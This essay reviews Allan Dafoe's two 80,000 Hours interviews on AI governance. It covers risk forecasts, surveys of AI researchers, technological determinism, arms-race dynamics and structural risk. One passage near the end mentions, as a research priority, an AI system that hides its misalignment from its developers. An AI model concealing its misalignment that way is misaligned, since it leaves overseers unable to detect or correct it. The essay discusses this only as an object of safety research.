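# Allan Dafoe's 80,000 Hours interviews on AI governance, 2018 and 2025

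## The two interviews and the predictions of 2018

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who studies how advanced artificial intelligence could change politics, especially relations between great powers, and how people might govern the technology. Robert Wiblin has interviewed him twice for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit.

Wiblin and Harris (2018) released the first interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, on 18 May 2018, about six months after the recording. In it, Dafoe mentions that he has just come from lunch after his talk at EA Global London, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* (2017) page dates the conference to 3–5 November 2017, and Dafoe lists the talk on his website. The second interview,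 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* (2025), came out on 14 February 2025 and runs for 2 hours 44 minutes. It was also recorded some time before its release. Dafoe already knows that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has won a Nobel Prize, so the conversation took place after 9 October 2024, and he talks about meetings in November as current business.

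In 2017 Dafoe led the Center for the Governance of AI, a group of about a dozen people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had come to AI from research on war. He told Wiblin that for years he would end conversations about AI by assuring friends that there was still time, because machines still lost to people at the board game Go. Then in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo began beating the best players. Dafoe had planned to take up AI once he had tenure, but he now wrote to the institute's Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. By the second interview he worked at Google DeepMind.

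Several terms recur in both interviews. In 2018, Dafoe described transformative AI as AI that "could radically disrupt wealth, power, or world order", which a system with one narrow skill might do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, does better than skilled humans at most tasks. Alignment means making an AI system behave as the people who deploy it intend. AI governance means the rules, institutions and norms for developing and using AI, and also the study of them.

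Dafoe used "governance" more narrowly when he laid out his research agenda in 2018. He put trends in AI, the strategic properties of advanced systems and the difficulty of making them safe under "technical landscape". "AI politics" covered how companies, governments and the public each pursue their interests as they understand them. For "AI governance", he made the hopeful assumption that all these groups could cooperate, and asked what they should build, with what constitution, and whose values it should embody. He had few answers yet, which he attributed more to lack of time than to the difficulty of the problems.

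### Four dangers from AI that already existed

Wiblin asked what Dafoe would say to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. Part of the reply was about insurance: if you can't confidently rule out a very large risk, somebody should be working on it. The more interesting part was a thought experiment. Suppose AI research stopped, with no better algorithms and no further progress in chips, and people only collected more data, built more sensors and added more computers. Dafoe thought that extreme risks could still follow, and he counted four. (The episode summary, which 80,000 Hours wrote, has five, because it lists autonomous weapons apart from surveillance.)

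The predictions are hard to score because research did not stop. Evidence from 2026 concerns systems far more advanced than those of 2017, so it can show that a danger has arrived but not that the older technology would have been enough to cause it.

Dafoe described how AI could raise unemployment and inequality as industry used it to take over work. He pictured a country where people constantly lose their occupations and retrain, or one where much of the population has no work. Neither has happened on that scale. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, it is so far keeping newcomers out of jobs more than it is displacing established workers.

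Dafoe's worry about monopoly began with the economics of digital services. Serving one more customer costs almost nothing, and each customer supplies data that improves the algorithm, which attracts more customers. A company with a lead therefore tends to keep it, as Google, Facebook and Amazon had. Dafoe was concerned about the political result. Governments have favoured free trade because it makes every country richer. But if the profits from AI accumulate in the leading firm's country, governments elsewhere have a reason to protect and subsidise firms of their own, as governments have done in the oil, car and commercial aircraft industries. China, he said, was already doing this by keeping American companies out. In a talk in Boston in 2017, Dafoe called the prospect "AI nationalism" and asked what France or Saudi Arabia would do without a Google of its own.

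The monopoly half of this looks weaker than it did. In the 2025 interview, Dafoe cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI which imply that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. Rivals can therefore afford to match the leaders' earlier models, though by then the leaders have built better ones. Governments have become protective anyway, often more for security than for market share. Since October 2022, for example, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

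The danger Dafoe called "surveillance and control" needed no new technology. Cameras and software can identify people by face, gait or other behaviour, and a government can then track what they say and do, pick out likely opponents and aim persuasion at each of them. Wiblin thought the world was basically there already, since everyone carries a location detector in their pocket. Dafoe also raised the danger of robotic repression. Many authoritarian governments have fallen because soldiers would not fire on the crowd, and weapons whose chain of command does not pass through a human would remove that protection.

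On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that the governments left open whether the text will be binding. Even a binding text might not address Dafoe's concern, which was a government using such weapons against its own citizens in the street, because arms law of this kind mostly covers armed conflict.

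The last of the four concerned nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Missiles on submarines and mobile launchers are the hardest to destroy because an attacker doesn't know where they are. Dafoe thought AI might find most of them by analysing satellite images, signals from undersea sensors and people's behaviour on social networks. Hypersonic missiles leave less time to decide on a response, and the two technologies together give a government that fears losing its weapons a motive to use them early.

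Finding most of a country's submarines may not be enough for an attacker, though. If a country has ten submarines at sea and a rival has an independent 90% chance of tracking each one, the chance of tracking all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, and one surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. The fear of being tracked could be destabilising well before tracking is of any use to an attacker. Outsiders can hardly check how close any navy is to tracking a whole fleet, since a navy that could do so would have every reason to keep it secret.

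### Ten per cent in ten years

When Wiblin asked how soon AI would be dramatically better, Dafoe said that nobody knows, because science does not understand intelligence well enough and there are no other civilisations to take a base rate from. He relied instead on a survey of AI researchers, but warned that experts at building AI are not necessarily experts at forecasting it. From their combined answers he took a probability of about 10% for human-level AI within 10 years and about 30% within 25. Counted from the recording, those periods end in late 2027 and late 2042. He concluded only that the chance was high enough to take seriously. In Boston he had gone a little further, giving the researchers' estimate as 10–20% within 10 or 20 years and saying that, on reflection, it seemed right to him, and not only because of the survey.

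Dafoe had helped to run the survey, and he reported the results with Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In 2016 they wrote to researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, about one in five. The central question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimated the probability that it would exist by each of several fixed dates, and others estimated when that probability would reach each of several fixed levels. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% probability in 2061, the date that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also gives.

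The organisation AI Impacts has since repeated the survey. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers, drawn this time from six publication venues. They put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April 2026, still takes its figure for AI researchers' timelines from the 2023 round.

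These numbers have a serious problem. The 2023 survey also asked when every human occupation would become fully automatable, and the researchers' combined answer gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then they can do every job, so the 50% dates for the two questions should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Someone who wanted to play down Dafoe's argument could have quoted the occupations question and represented the survey just as faithfully.

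Later forecasts don't agree with one another either. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that in spring 2026 a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. AGI here means AI that beats the top tenth of human experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the human cost. This target is in one way easier than the older survey's, because it excludes physical work and a tenth of all other tasks, yet the date is slightly later.

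Recent evidence suggests that such forecasts tend to be too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, found that his own forecasts were also too slow. These results make Dafoe's use of the survey look cautious, although 18 months is a short test and underestimating near-term progress doesn't prove that a forecast for 2047 is wrong.

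Dafoe also used the 2016 survey to show what was at stake. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and Dafoe remarked in Boston that an industry doesn't often say this about its own work. Ten years later, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

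### Why progress might be sudden

Dafoe gave several reasons to expect a sudden jump in AI progress, a possibility that a steady curve of expert opinion can hide. He cited precedents such as the Atari game *Frostbite*. Programs could barely play it from 2013 to the middle of 2015, and extending that trend would have put human-level play somewhere between 2050 and 2100, but programs passed that level within about a year. He added that progress on other games was steadier. He also thought that many separate abilities might depend on one missing ingredient, such as a good internal model of the world, and that an AI system able to improve AI research could speed up the development of its successors.

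The rest of his case concerned "overhang", a stock of some input that builds up unused until a new system can exploit it all at once. With a hardware overhang, the world already has so many computers that the first AGI program, if it can run on a laptop, goes from no copies to many millions. Insight overhang consists of good ideas that human researchers have missed. Dafoe's example came from DeepMind, where Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos had a learning program estimate the whole spread of rewards that might follow an action, instead of only the average as earlier programs had. This improved performance more than many months of other work had, and in hindsight someone could have thought of it sooner. Data overhang is all the text, from Shakespeare to physics books, that a machine could use once it was able to understand it.

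Data overhang has held up well, though not quite in the order Dafoe described. He imagined an intelligent machine that would then read the library, whereas developers made capable language models by training them on the library. Insight overhang has held up less well, partly because his own remarks count against it. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he observes that key ideas behind neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive, and that once computing is cheap, somebody soon has the necessary idea. If so, few ideas that would work today remain unused, or at least few that a human could find.

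In his most striking argument, Dafoe compared the computing power needed to train an AI system with the computing power needed to run one copy of it. He put the ratio at between 1 million and 100 million to one, and worked with 10 million. If the first AGI had that ratio, its owner could use the same machines to run 10 million copies once training ended, and the world would go from no AGIs to 10 million.

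The arithmetic is right if the ratio compares training a system with running one copy for the same length of time, but Dafoe didn't say exactly what he was comparing. Let *R* be the computation for the whole of training divided by the computation for one use of the system, *t* the time that one use takes, and *D* the length of the training run. The same machines can then keep *R* × *t* / *D* copies busy. With a ratio of 10 million to one, that is 10 million copies if "one use" means running a copy for as long as training lasted. If it means a single answer that takes one second, after thirty days of training (about 2.6 million seconds), it is about four copies. Newer systems also get some of their ability from doing more computation at the moment of use, so each copy takes more computation to run. Whoever can afford to train a system can still usually afford to run many copies, but the size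 of the jump depends on details that the ratio leaves out.

The best evidence so far is against sudden jumps in AI's ability to do ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Improvement was broad and continuous, with little sign of jumps in a few narrow areas. However, these success rates are averages over many kinds of work, and the data end before the acceleration in AI research that evaluators reported in 2026.

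### "Every task" and "most tasks"

By the second interview, Dafoe had a more careful account of the AGI that people were forecasting. *Levels of AGI* (2023), which he co-wrote with Meredith Ringel Morris and others, grades systems by how general they are and how well they perform compared with skilled adults. A system at the 50th percentile is "competent", one at the 90th is "expert", and one at the 99th is "virtuoso". Dafoe told Wiblin that AGI is a large space of possible systems, and that people are mistaken to think of it as a single machine with a human's mix of strengths and weaknesses. He said any real system will be far better than people at some things while still poor at others.

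Dafoe's 2025 definition of AGI therefore refers to "most tasks". He allowed that "most" could mean 50% or 99%, and preferred a high figure, but he advised against 100% because a few odd tasks may take a long time to automate, and most of the effect on society will come before then. If AI beat skilled workers at 990 of an economy's 1,000 tasks, AGI would have arrived by his 2025 definition, with upheaval in work and politics well under way, but by the survey's definition it might still be decades away. Any given system reaches "most" no later than it reaches "every", so the survey figures he quoted in 2018 are, if anything, too low for the threshold he later decided was worth watching.

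Dafoe kept the term AGI rather than "transformative AI", which people often define by an economic impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He argued that a narrow system could have that impact, so the phrase does not imply generality, and he expected general systems to prevail over narrow ones. The best language model for poetry is often the best for e-mail and history too, because what a model learns from one subject helps it with the others.

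### The researchers' own jobs

Dafoe found it odd that experts in the surveys often expected machine-learning research to be automated last or nearly last, even later than human-level AI. He offered the explanation that everybody thinks their own job is especially hard, but said there was also a case that improving AI really is the last thing people will fully hand over. Wiblin leaned the other way, suggesting that much of the work is a loop of having an idea, devising a test, running it and keeping what helps, which might be easier to automate than researchers would like.

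The experts' answers are inconsistent here too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median researcher in 2023 gave a 25% chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. AI research is one of those tasks, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first.

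Events since then favour Wiblin. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates were uneven, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These tasks are much smaller than a whole job, and staff presumably choose ones they expect an agent to manage. Still, agents already do a fair amount of the work that the surveyed researchers expected to keep longest.

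*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, predicting that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the co-authors, had given only even odds that this would happen before 2029. The forecast starts from an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times.

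## The historical case that competition drives technology

Lifland and colleagues allow that developers could deliberately slow AI down, and Dafoe has long been interested in questions of this kind. He began a PhD at Cornell in science and technology studies, hoping to work on AI, and wrote a master's thesis on technological determinism, the family of views that technology, or the pressures around it, shapes society more than people's choices do. *On Technological Determinism* (2015) opens with the question of who, if anyone, controls technological change. Dafoe answers, there and in the 2025 interview, roughly that people can do what they like with a new technology for as long as their rivals let them.

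### Determinists and constructivists

Some long trends look as if nobody is steering them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe mentions Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and Germany and Japan's return to their pre-war economic paths within a decade of the Second World War. Few people would have chosen some of these trends. Farming spread even though the evidence suggests it made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. Dafoe concludes that history can't just be the sum of what everybody is trying to do, because some systems counteract people's efforts to change them.

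From the 1960s to the 1980s, several scholars treated technology as a force in its own right. Jacques Ellul wrote of "la technique", the most functional way of doing things, which people choose under pressure. Lewis Mumford described society as "the Machine", with humans as its cogs, and Langdon Winner wrote about technology as autonomous. A later generation, the social constructivists, objected that nobody could find this machine in the historical record. When they studied particular inventions, they found people with ideas and interests who argued over what a bicycle should look like and tried designs that failed. Dafoe's department at Cornell belonged to this school. He recalls learning there that determinism was a straw man, a label critics used for a position no serious person held.

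The constructivists also had a political worry that people who think a technology is inevitable stop asking whether they want it. Dotson (2015) studied how citizens come to see some technologies as unavoidable, and linked this to an antidemocratic slant that scholars had long seen in determinism. The worry still appears in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper on information retrieval (the science behind search engines), which describes computing as dominated by the belief that an AI future is inevitable and urges researchers to choose the future they want. Dafoe replies that a naive picture of what is possible doesn't help people who want to change history, because they will put their effort where the system cancels it out.

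Dafoe noticed that the two camps mostly used different methods. Scholars who study events close up, through interviews and records of particular decisions, tend to reach constructivist conclusions, while those who study change over centuries tend to reach determinist ones. He calls this a robust finding about the literature. He compares the determinists to someone who notices that the tide is high when the Moon is overhead. The pattern is real and needs an explanation, even though scientists who study how wind and falling rocks make waves might laugh at this "Moon determinism" because nobody can yet say how the Moon would pull on water.

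The correlation between method and conclusion suggests that both camps could be correct about the things they study, but it doesn't settle who is right. Scholars' existing beliefs may also partly determine their methods, since someone who already believes in large impersonal forces is unlikely to spend five years on the records of one bicycle firm. The determinists still need to identify a mechanism.

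### How competition forces people through the door

Dafoe starts from an old argument against technological determinism, that technology only opens a door and nobody has to walk through it. He agrees, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

When a new technology appears, groups adopt it, ignore it or ban it according to their ideas and tastes. Then one group uses it in a way that brings in more wealth or military power. That group grows and buys up resources or threatens its neighbours, who either copy it or lose resources and territory to it. Either way, the technology ends up almost everywhere. This can happen even if nobody wanted it, and people may be worse off as a result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI bit by bit, quotes MacInnes and colleagues' blunt version of this argument, that under competition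 "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Even a small advantage can matter if the competition lasts long enough. If two countries start out equal and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 1%, the first is 2.7 times as large after a century and about seven times as large after two. For the first few decades, people in the slower country would hardly notice the gap, which is one reason people can feel that they are choosing technologies freely.

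In his thesis, Dafoe arranged such tests in layers, with psychology and local circumstances at the bottom, then culture, then economic and military competition, and the natural environment at the top. He put the environment at the top because a society can beat all its neighbours and still exhaust its land. A new style of art, for example, can flourish in one town on enthusiasm alone, but to spread everywhere it needs money and must avoid provoking anyone powerful.

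Wiblin objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and surely doesn't set its housing policy for fear of invasion by France. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined a great deal, though he thought that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics almost anywhere. He also argued that competition has an effect even without open war because people anticipate it. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building and crashing one plane after another. Governments and firms likewise imagine what would happen if they fell behind, and act before it does. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he takes from a historian of aviation.

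Anticipation of competition makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test. If a government builds railways because it fears its neighbours, Dafoe can credit competition, while a constructivist can credit the government's ideology of national greatness, and the documents will look much the same. Dafoe admits this difficulty, and it is why he looked for a case in which people resisted a useful technology until someone visibly forced them to accept it.

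Dafoe takes a smaller example, from Britain, from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain kept a patchwork of local power stations, which suited its taste for local self-government, until the extra cost became too much and it built a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament passed the act that set up the grid in 1926, and the grid was running in the 1930s. The First World War, which had shown how badly the patchwork served industry, fits his argument better.

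### Did Japan give up the gun?

Dafoe's main example is Japan, which he had used in his thesis and mentioned to Wiblin in 2018. As he tells it, the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from the early 1600s, restored a feudal order with the samurai at the top. They gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people had forgotten the technology. This lasted about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated their cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to use when they wanted the shelling to stop. He promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, whose leaders set out to learn everything they could from the West. Wiblin added that Japan could fall so far behind only because it was an island.

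The part about forgetting guns is wrong. It matches a story that Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made popular in 1979. Enomoto reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s because the archives contradict it. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, for instance, villagers had more than 1,000 firearms, while the domain's warriors had only 200. After a rebellion in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back the next year. Farmers needed guns to keep boar and deer off their crops.

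Dafoe is right about the stipends, however. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how the shogunate paid gunsmiths at its authorised centre whether or not they made anything, so that they wouldn't sell weapons elsewhere. At Sakai, another centre, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year around 1700. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 firearms, most of them old, stayed in circulation, but the technology stopped improving. The Japanese had known of the flintlock, a better firing mechanism, since 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but it remained only a gift and a curiosity.

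In one way, the corrected history supports Dafoe's argument better than his own version does. Japan took up guns quickly while its warlords were fighting each other. After the fighting ended, gunsmiths kept making them in large numbers for some decades, partly for farmers and hunters, but had little reason to improve them, as his mechanism implies. But Dafoe wanted an example of a community that rejected something useful, and Japan is no longer a good one. Keeping guns scarce and old-fashioned was very useful to a regime whose likeliest enemies were its own lords. And Japan could not have given up the steamships that were decisive in 1853, because it had never had any.

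China complicates the case further. Britain had forced it to open more ports by 1842, eleven years before Perry reached Japan, yet comparable economic reform came to China about three decades after the Meiji Restoration. China had the means to reform sooner. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (2025), which compares how the two states modernised, describes nineteenth-century China as large, populous and wealthy. "Adopt or lose out" fits both countries, since Japan adopted and China lost out, but for that reason it can't predict which outcome a government is heading for. Competition explains why neither country could carry on as before, but their rulers' beliefs, and their power to act on them, have to explain much of the rest.

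Dafoe likes the Japanese case because it is unusually clear-cut, which is also a reason for some caution. *Guns and Government*, a comparison of Europe and Japan, covers a similar dispute about whether gunpowder remade European states, and suggests that the determinist side has been more popular with the public partly because its story is simple.

### Nuclear control and talk of an arms race

The same problem comes up in the less theoretical 2018 interview, when Wiblin asks whether AI is just another dangerous technology like nuclear weapons. Dafoe thought AI would be harder to control. Countries can manage without nuclear energy, useful as it is, whereas AI could transform every sector of the economy, as electricity did, so the incentive to develop it is much greater. AI's dangerous parts are also hard to separate from its useful ones. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which American officials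 and scientists wrote in 1946, identified the steps in producing nuclear material that a country was unlikely to take unless it was considering a bomb, and inspectors could concentrate on those. An AI system built for a harmless task can often do a harmful one. The nearest thing to an enrichment plant is a data centre full of advanced chips, which also serves ordinary customers.

The report led to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put the dangerous steps under international control, which the Soviet Union refused. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris' listeners that the world had almost achieved strong global governance of a powerful technology. He largely blamed Stalin for the failure, so he didn't regard it as a fair test of whether such control can work. Under his own theory, though, almost any Soviet leader would have felt pressure to refuse, because the Americans already had the bomb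 and the Soviets did not.

Dafoe was also wary of the phrase "arms race", which does not describe companies competing for staff. But he thought a race between countries could begin merely because each believed the other was racing. A country that thinks its rival considers AI strategic has to worry about what the rival will do, even if it doesn't consider AI strategic itself. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin was chatting on television with students about their science projects, and he also said that Russia would share its AI with everyone. The Associated Press picked out the one line, and national security thinkers around the world took it seriously. Dafoe preferred the words of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had warned of a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. He thought this described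 the problem without alarming military leaders.

This warning doesn't obviously fit the theory Dafoe had already published in 2015. If competition forces everyone to race, careful wording should hardly matter. Whether wording matters depends on what a country gains by racing while the other holds back. Suppose each of two countries gets 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Let *p* be the chance that the other country races.

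- If racing alone is worth 3, holding back yields 4(1 − *p*) on average and racing yields 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Holding back is better as long as *p* is below one third. A careless remark that raises *p* from 20% to 40% can start a race that neither side wanted.
- If racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever *p* is, and nothing anyone says makes a difference.

Dafoe's 2018 warning makes sense in the first situation, where the talk causes harm through anticipation, much as competition does in his theory. His Japanese case is closer to the second. The first was a reasonable guess in 2017, when few governments knew how valuable AI would be to them, but it is less clearly reasonable now.

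### What people can still steer

Dafoe still thinks deliberate effort can make a difference. Design choices have lasting effects, he says. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Systems also gather momentum, so once a city has spread out to suit cars, it is hard to bring back a dense centre for pedestrians. He therefore advises people to think hard before the first large investment in a new kind of infrastructure. But he suspects that people often exaggerate these effects, and that societies usually took the path that costs and benefits favoured anyway.

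The proposal Dafoe takes most seriously is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. His model is the seatbelt, which people could have had ready before cars arrived, because they didn't need a combustion engine to see that a strap would help in a crash. Other examples would be a vaccine developed ahead of an expected disease, and solar power if it had become cheap early enough to displace fossil fuels.

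The history of the seatbelt is less encouraging than Dafoe's use of it suggests. Edward Claghorn patented a safety belt in the United States in 1885, a year before Karl Benz patented his motor car. Volvo began fitting the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the American government did not require belts in new cars until 1968. The idea came early, but manufacturers were slow to fit belts and drivers were slow to wear them. Developing a protection first does little good if nobody has a reason to adopt it, as one would expect from Dafoe's own theory.

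Dafoe has two doubts about whether people can steer between technologies. First, they would have to see two paths that would both work, and a person who can reliably see even one could get rich from it. Second, they would have to foresee where each path leads, including all the later inventions that branch off from it, and people have a poor record of doing that. Wiblin answered that AI safety doesn't need such foresight because almost everyone wants AI systems to do as their users ask, so the task is only to do more of what is already under way. Dafoe agreed that the work was a very good bet.

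Dafoe still worried about how much difference safety research makes, because an assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product and companies have to work on alignment anyway. Researchers who cared about the safety of AGI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dafoe guessed that without them the technique might have come about two years later, when companies needed it. He therefore wants safety researchers to look for problems that the market won't solve in time, such as a system that hides its misalignment from its developers. He is interested in AI systems that are good at cooperating for the same reason. Two years is a meaningful delay in a field moving as fast as AI is now, although a technique that makes AI more useful may speed up the whole field along with its safety.

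### Technologies that people have held back

Critics point to cases that technological determinism struggles to explain. Katja Grace, who ran the survey of AI researchers with Dafoe, collected some of them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). They include human cloning, genetic modification of people, geoengineering, and vaccines that regulators held up for decades. Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that restraint is more common than people assume. The historian Alex Roland similarly argues that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites Roland in arguing that governments and institutions help to steer technology.

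Dafoe can accept most of these examples. His theory concerns technologies that give their users a large advantage over rivals, and cloning a human doesn't give a country one. Genetic modification is harder for his theory to explain, because a country that raised its children's abilities might gain a great deal, yet hardly any country has tried. Perhaps the benefit is too distant, since the children would take twenty years to grow up. AI brings benefits within months, so the examples of restraint are weaker evidence about AI than their number suggests. Grace also has an argument that doesn't depend on these examples. If advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, including the people who build it, then winning the race is worth nothing, and a selfish country that understood this would hold back.

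Others think Dafoe overestimates how much choice people have over technology. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, argues that people discover technologies more than they choose them. It notes that inventors working separately often reach the same idea at about the same time, and that civilisations that had never met developed similar tools and institutions. The company concludes that full automation is inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to speed it up or wait for others to do it. Dafoe partly agrees about timing, since he thinks somebody soon finds the key ideas in AI once computing is cheap. But the timing of inventions is weak evidence of how people will deploy them, or under what rules. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in its conclusion.

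### The calls to slow down in 2026

Leaders and staff of competing AI companies have recently supported efforts to slow or pace AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

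Dafoe's theory would lead one to expect this behavior from worried competitors. They are mainly asking for rules that also bind their rivals, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground. However, a company gives up little by asking, and the rules might benefit the companies that ask for them. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms would be using regulation to protect themselves.

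American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose best models are some months behind American ones. That lead protects the United States somewhat as the sea protected Japan. A wait of 60 to 90 days might fit within that lead, but a pause of several years would not, unless China agreed to pause too.

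## The theoretical case for AI systems that can cooperate

A pause would bind both the United States and China only if each government believed that the other had stopped. Dafoe has argued since 2019 that situations like this are dangerous even if every AI system works as designed and nobody means any harm.

### Structural risk

At the time, people who worried about AI mostly divided the dangers into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed also looking at how a technology changes the incentives of the people around it, and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use it. After an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so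 steep than what set it off. A rough test for whether a risk is structural in this sense is whether it would remain if you replaced one person with somebody kinder or more careful.

They used the railways of 1914 as an example. European armies planned to mobilise by interlocking timetables, so a government had to decide quickly and could hardly stop halfway. On one well-known account, which historians still dispute, this helped push governments into war even though they mostly thought they were defending themselves. The trains themselves worked well. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe adds the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The weapons had no design flaw and both countries' leaders were legitimate, yet they risked nuclear war because of their rivalry.

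One can object that this lets people off too lightly, since Khrushchev chose to send the missiles. Commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Dafoe describes structural risk as upstream of accidents and misuse, making them more or less likely, so he would presumably answer that it isn't a separate third category.

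Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Engineers had switched off its emergency braking, partly because sudden stops would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The article perhaps puts too much weight on these incentives, which made an ordinary technical fault deadlier. American investigators reported later in 2019 that the software had also failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

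The railway example also shows why developers can't find structural risks by testing a model. An engineer could measure a locomotive's speed and brakes for years without learning that it would shorten a diplomatic crisis, because that effect depended on borders, alliances and war plans. Dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, might show that a model is good at tracking submarines, but not how a rival government would react to the news. Dafoe concludes that governments have to deal with these risks, and do so jointly when the risks cross borders.

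### Is alignment enough, and is it necessary?

In 2025, Dafoe goes further and argues that alignment is not sufficient for a good outcome. He also argues that it isn't strictly necessary, which he admits is a strong claim.

Making every AI system do exactly what its operator wants might not be enough, because the great powers would then have very capable systems serving governments that are in conflict with each other. Dafoe thinks the nuclear brinkmanship of the Cold War arguably did humanity more harm, in expectation, than the world wars did. This is plausible, because if a nuclear war would have killed a billion people, a 10% chance of one amounts to 100 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of both world wars together.

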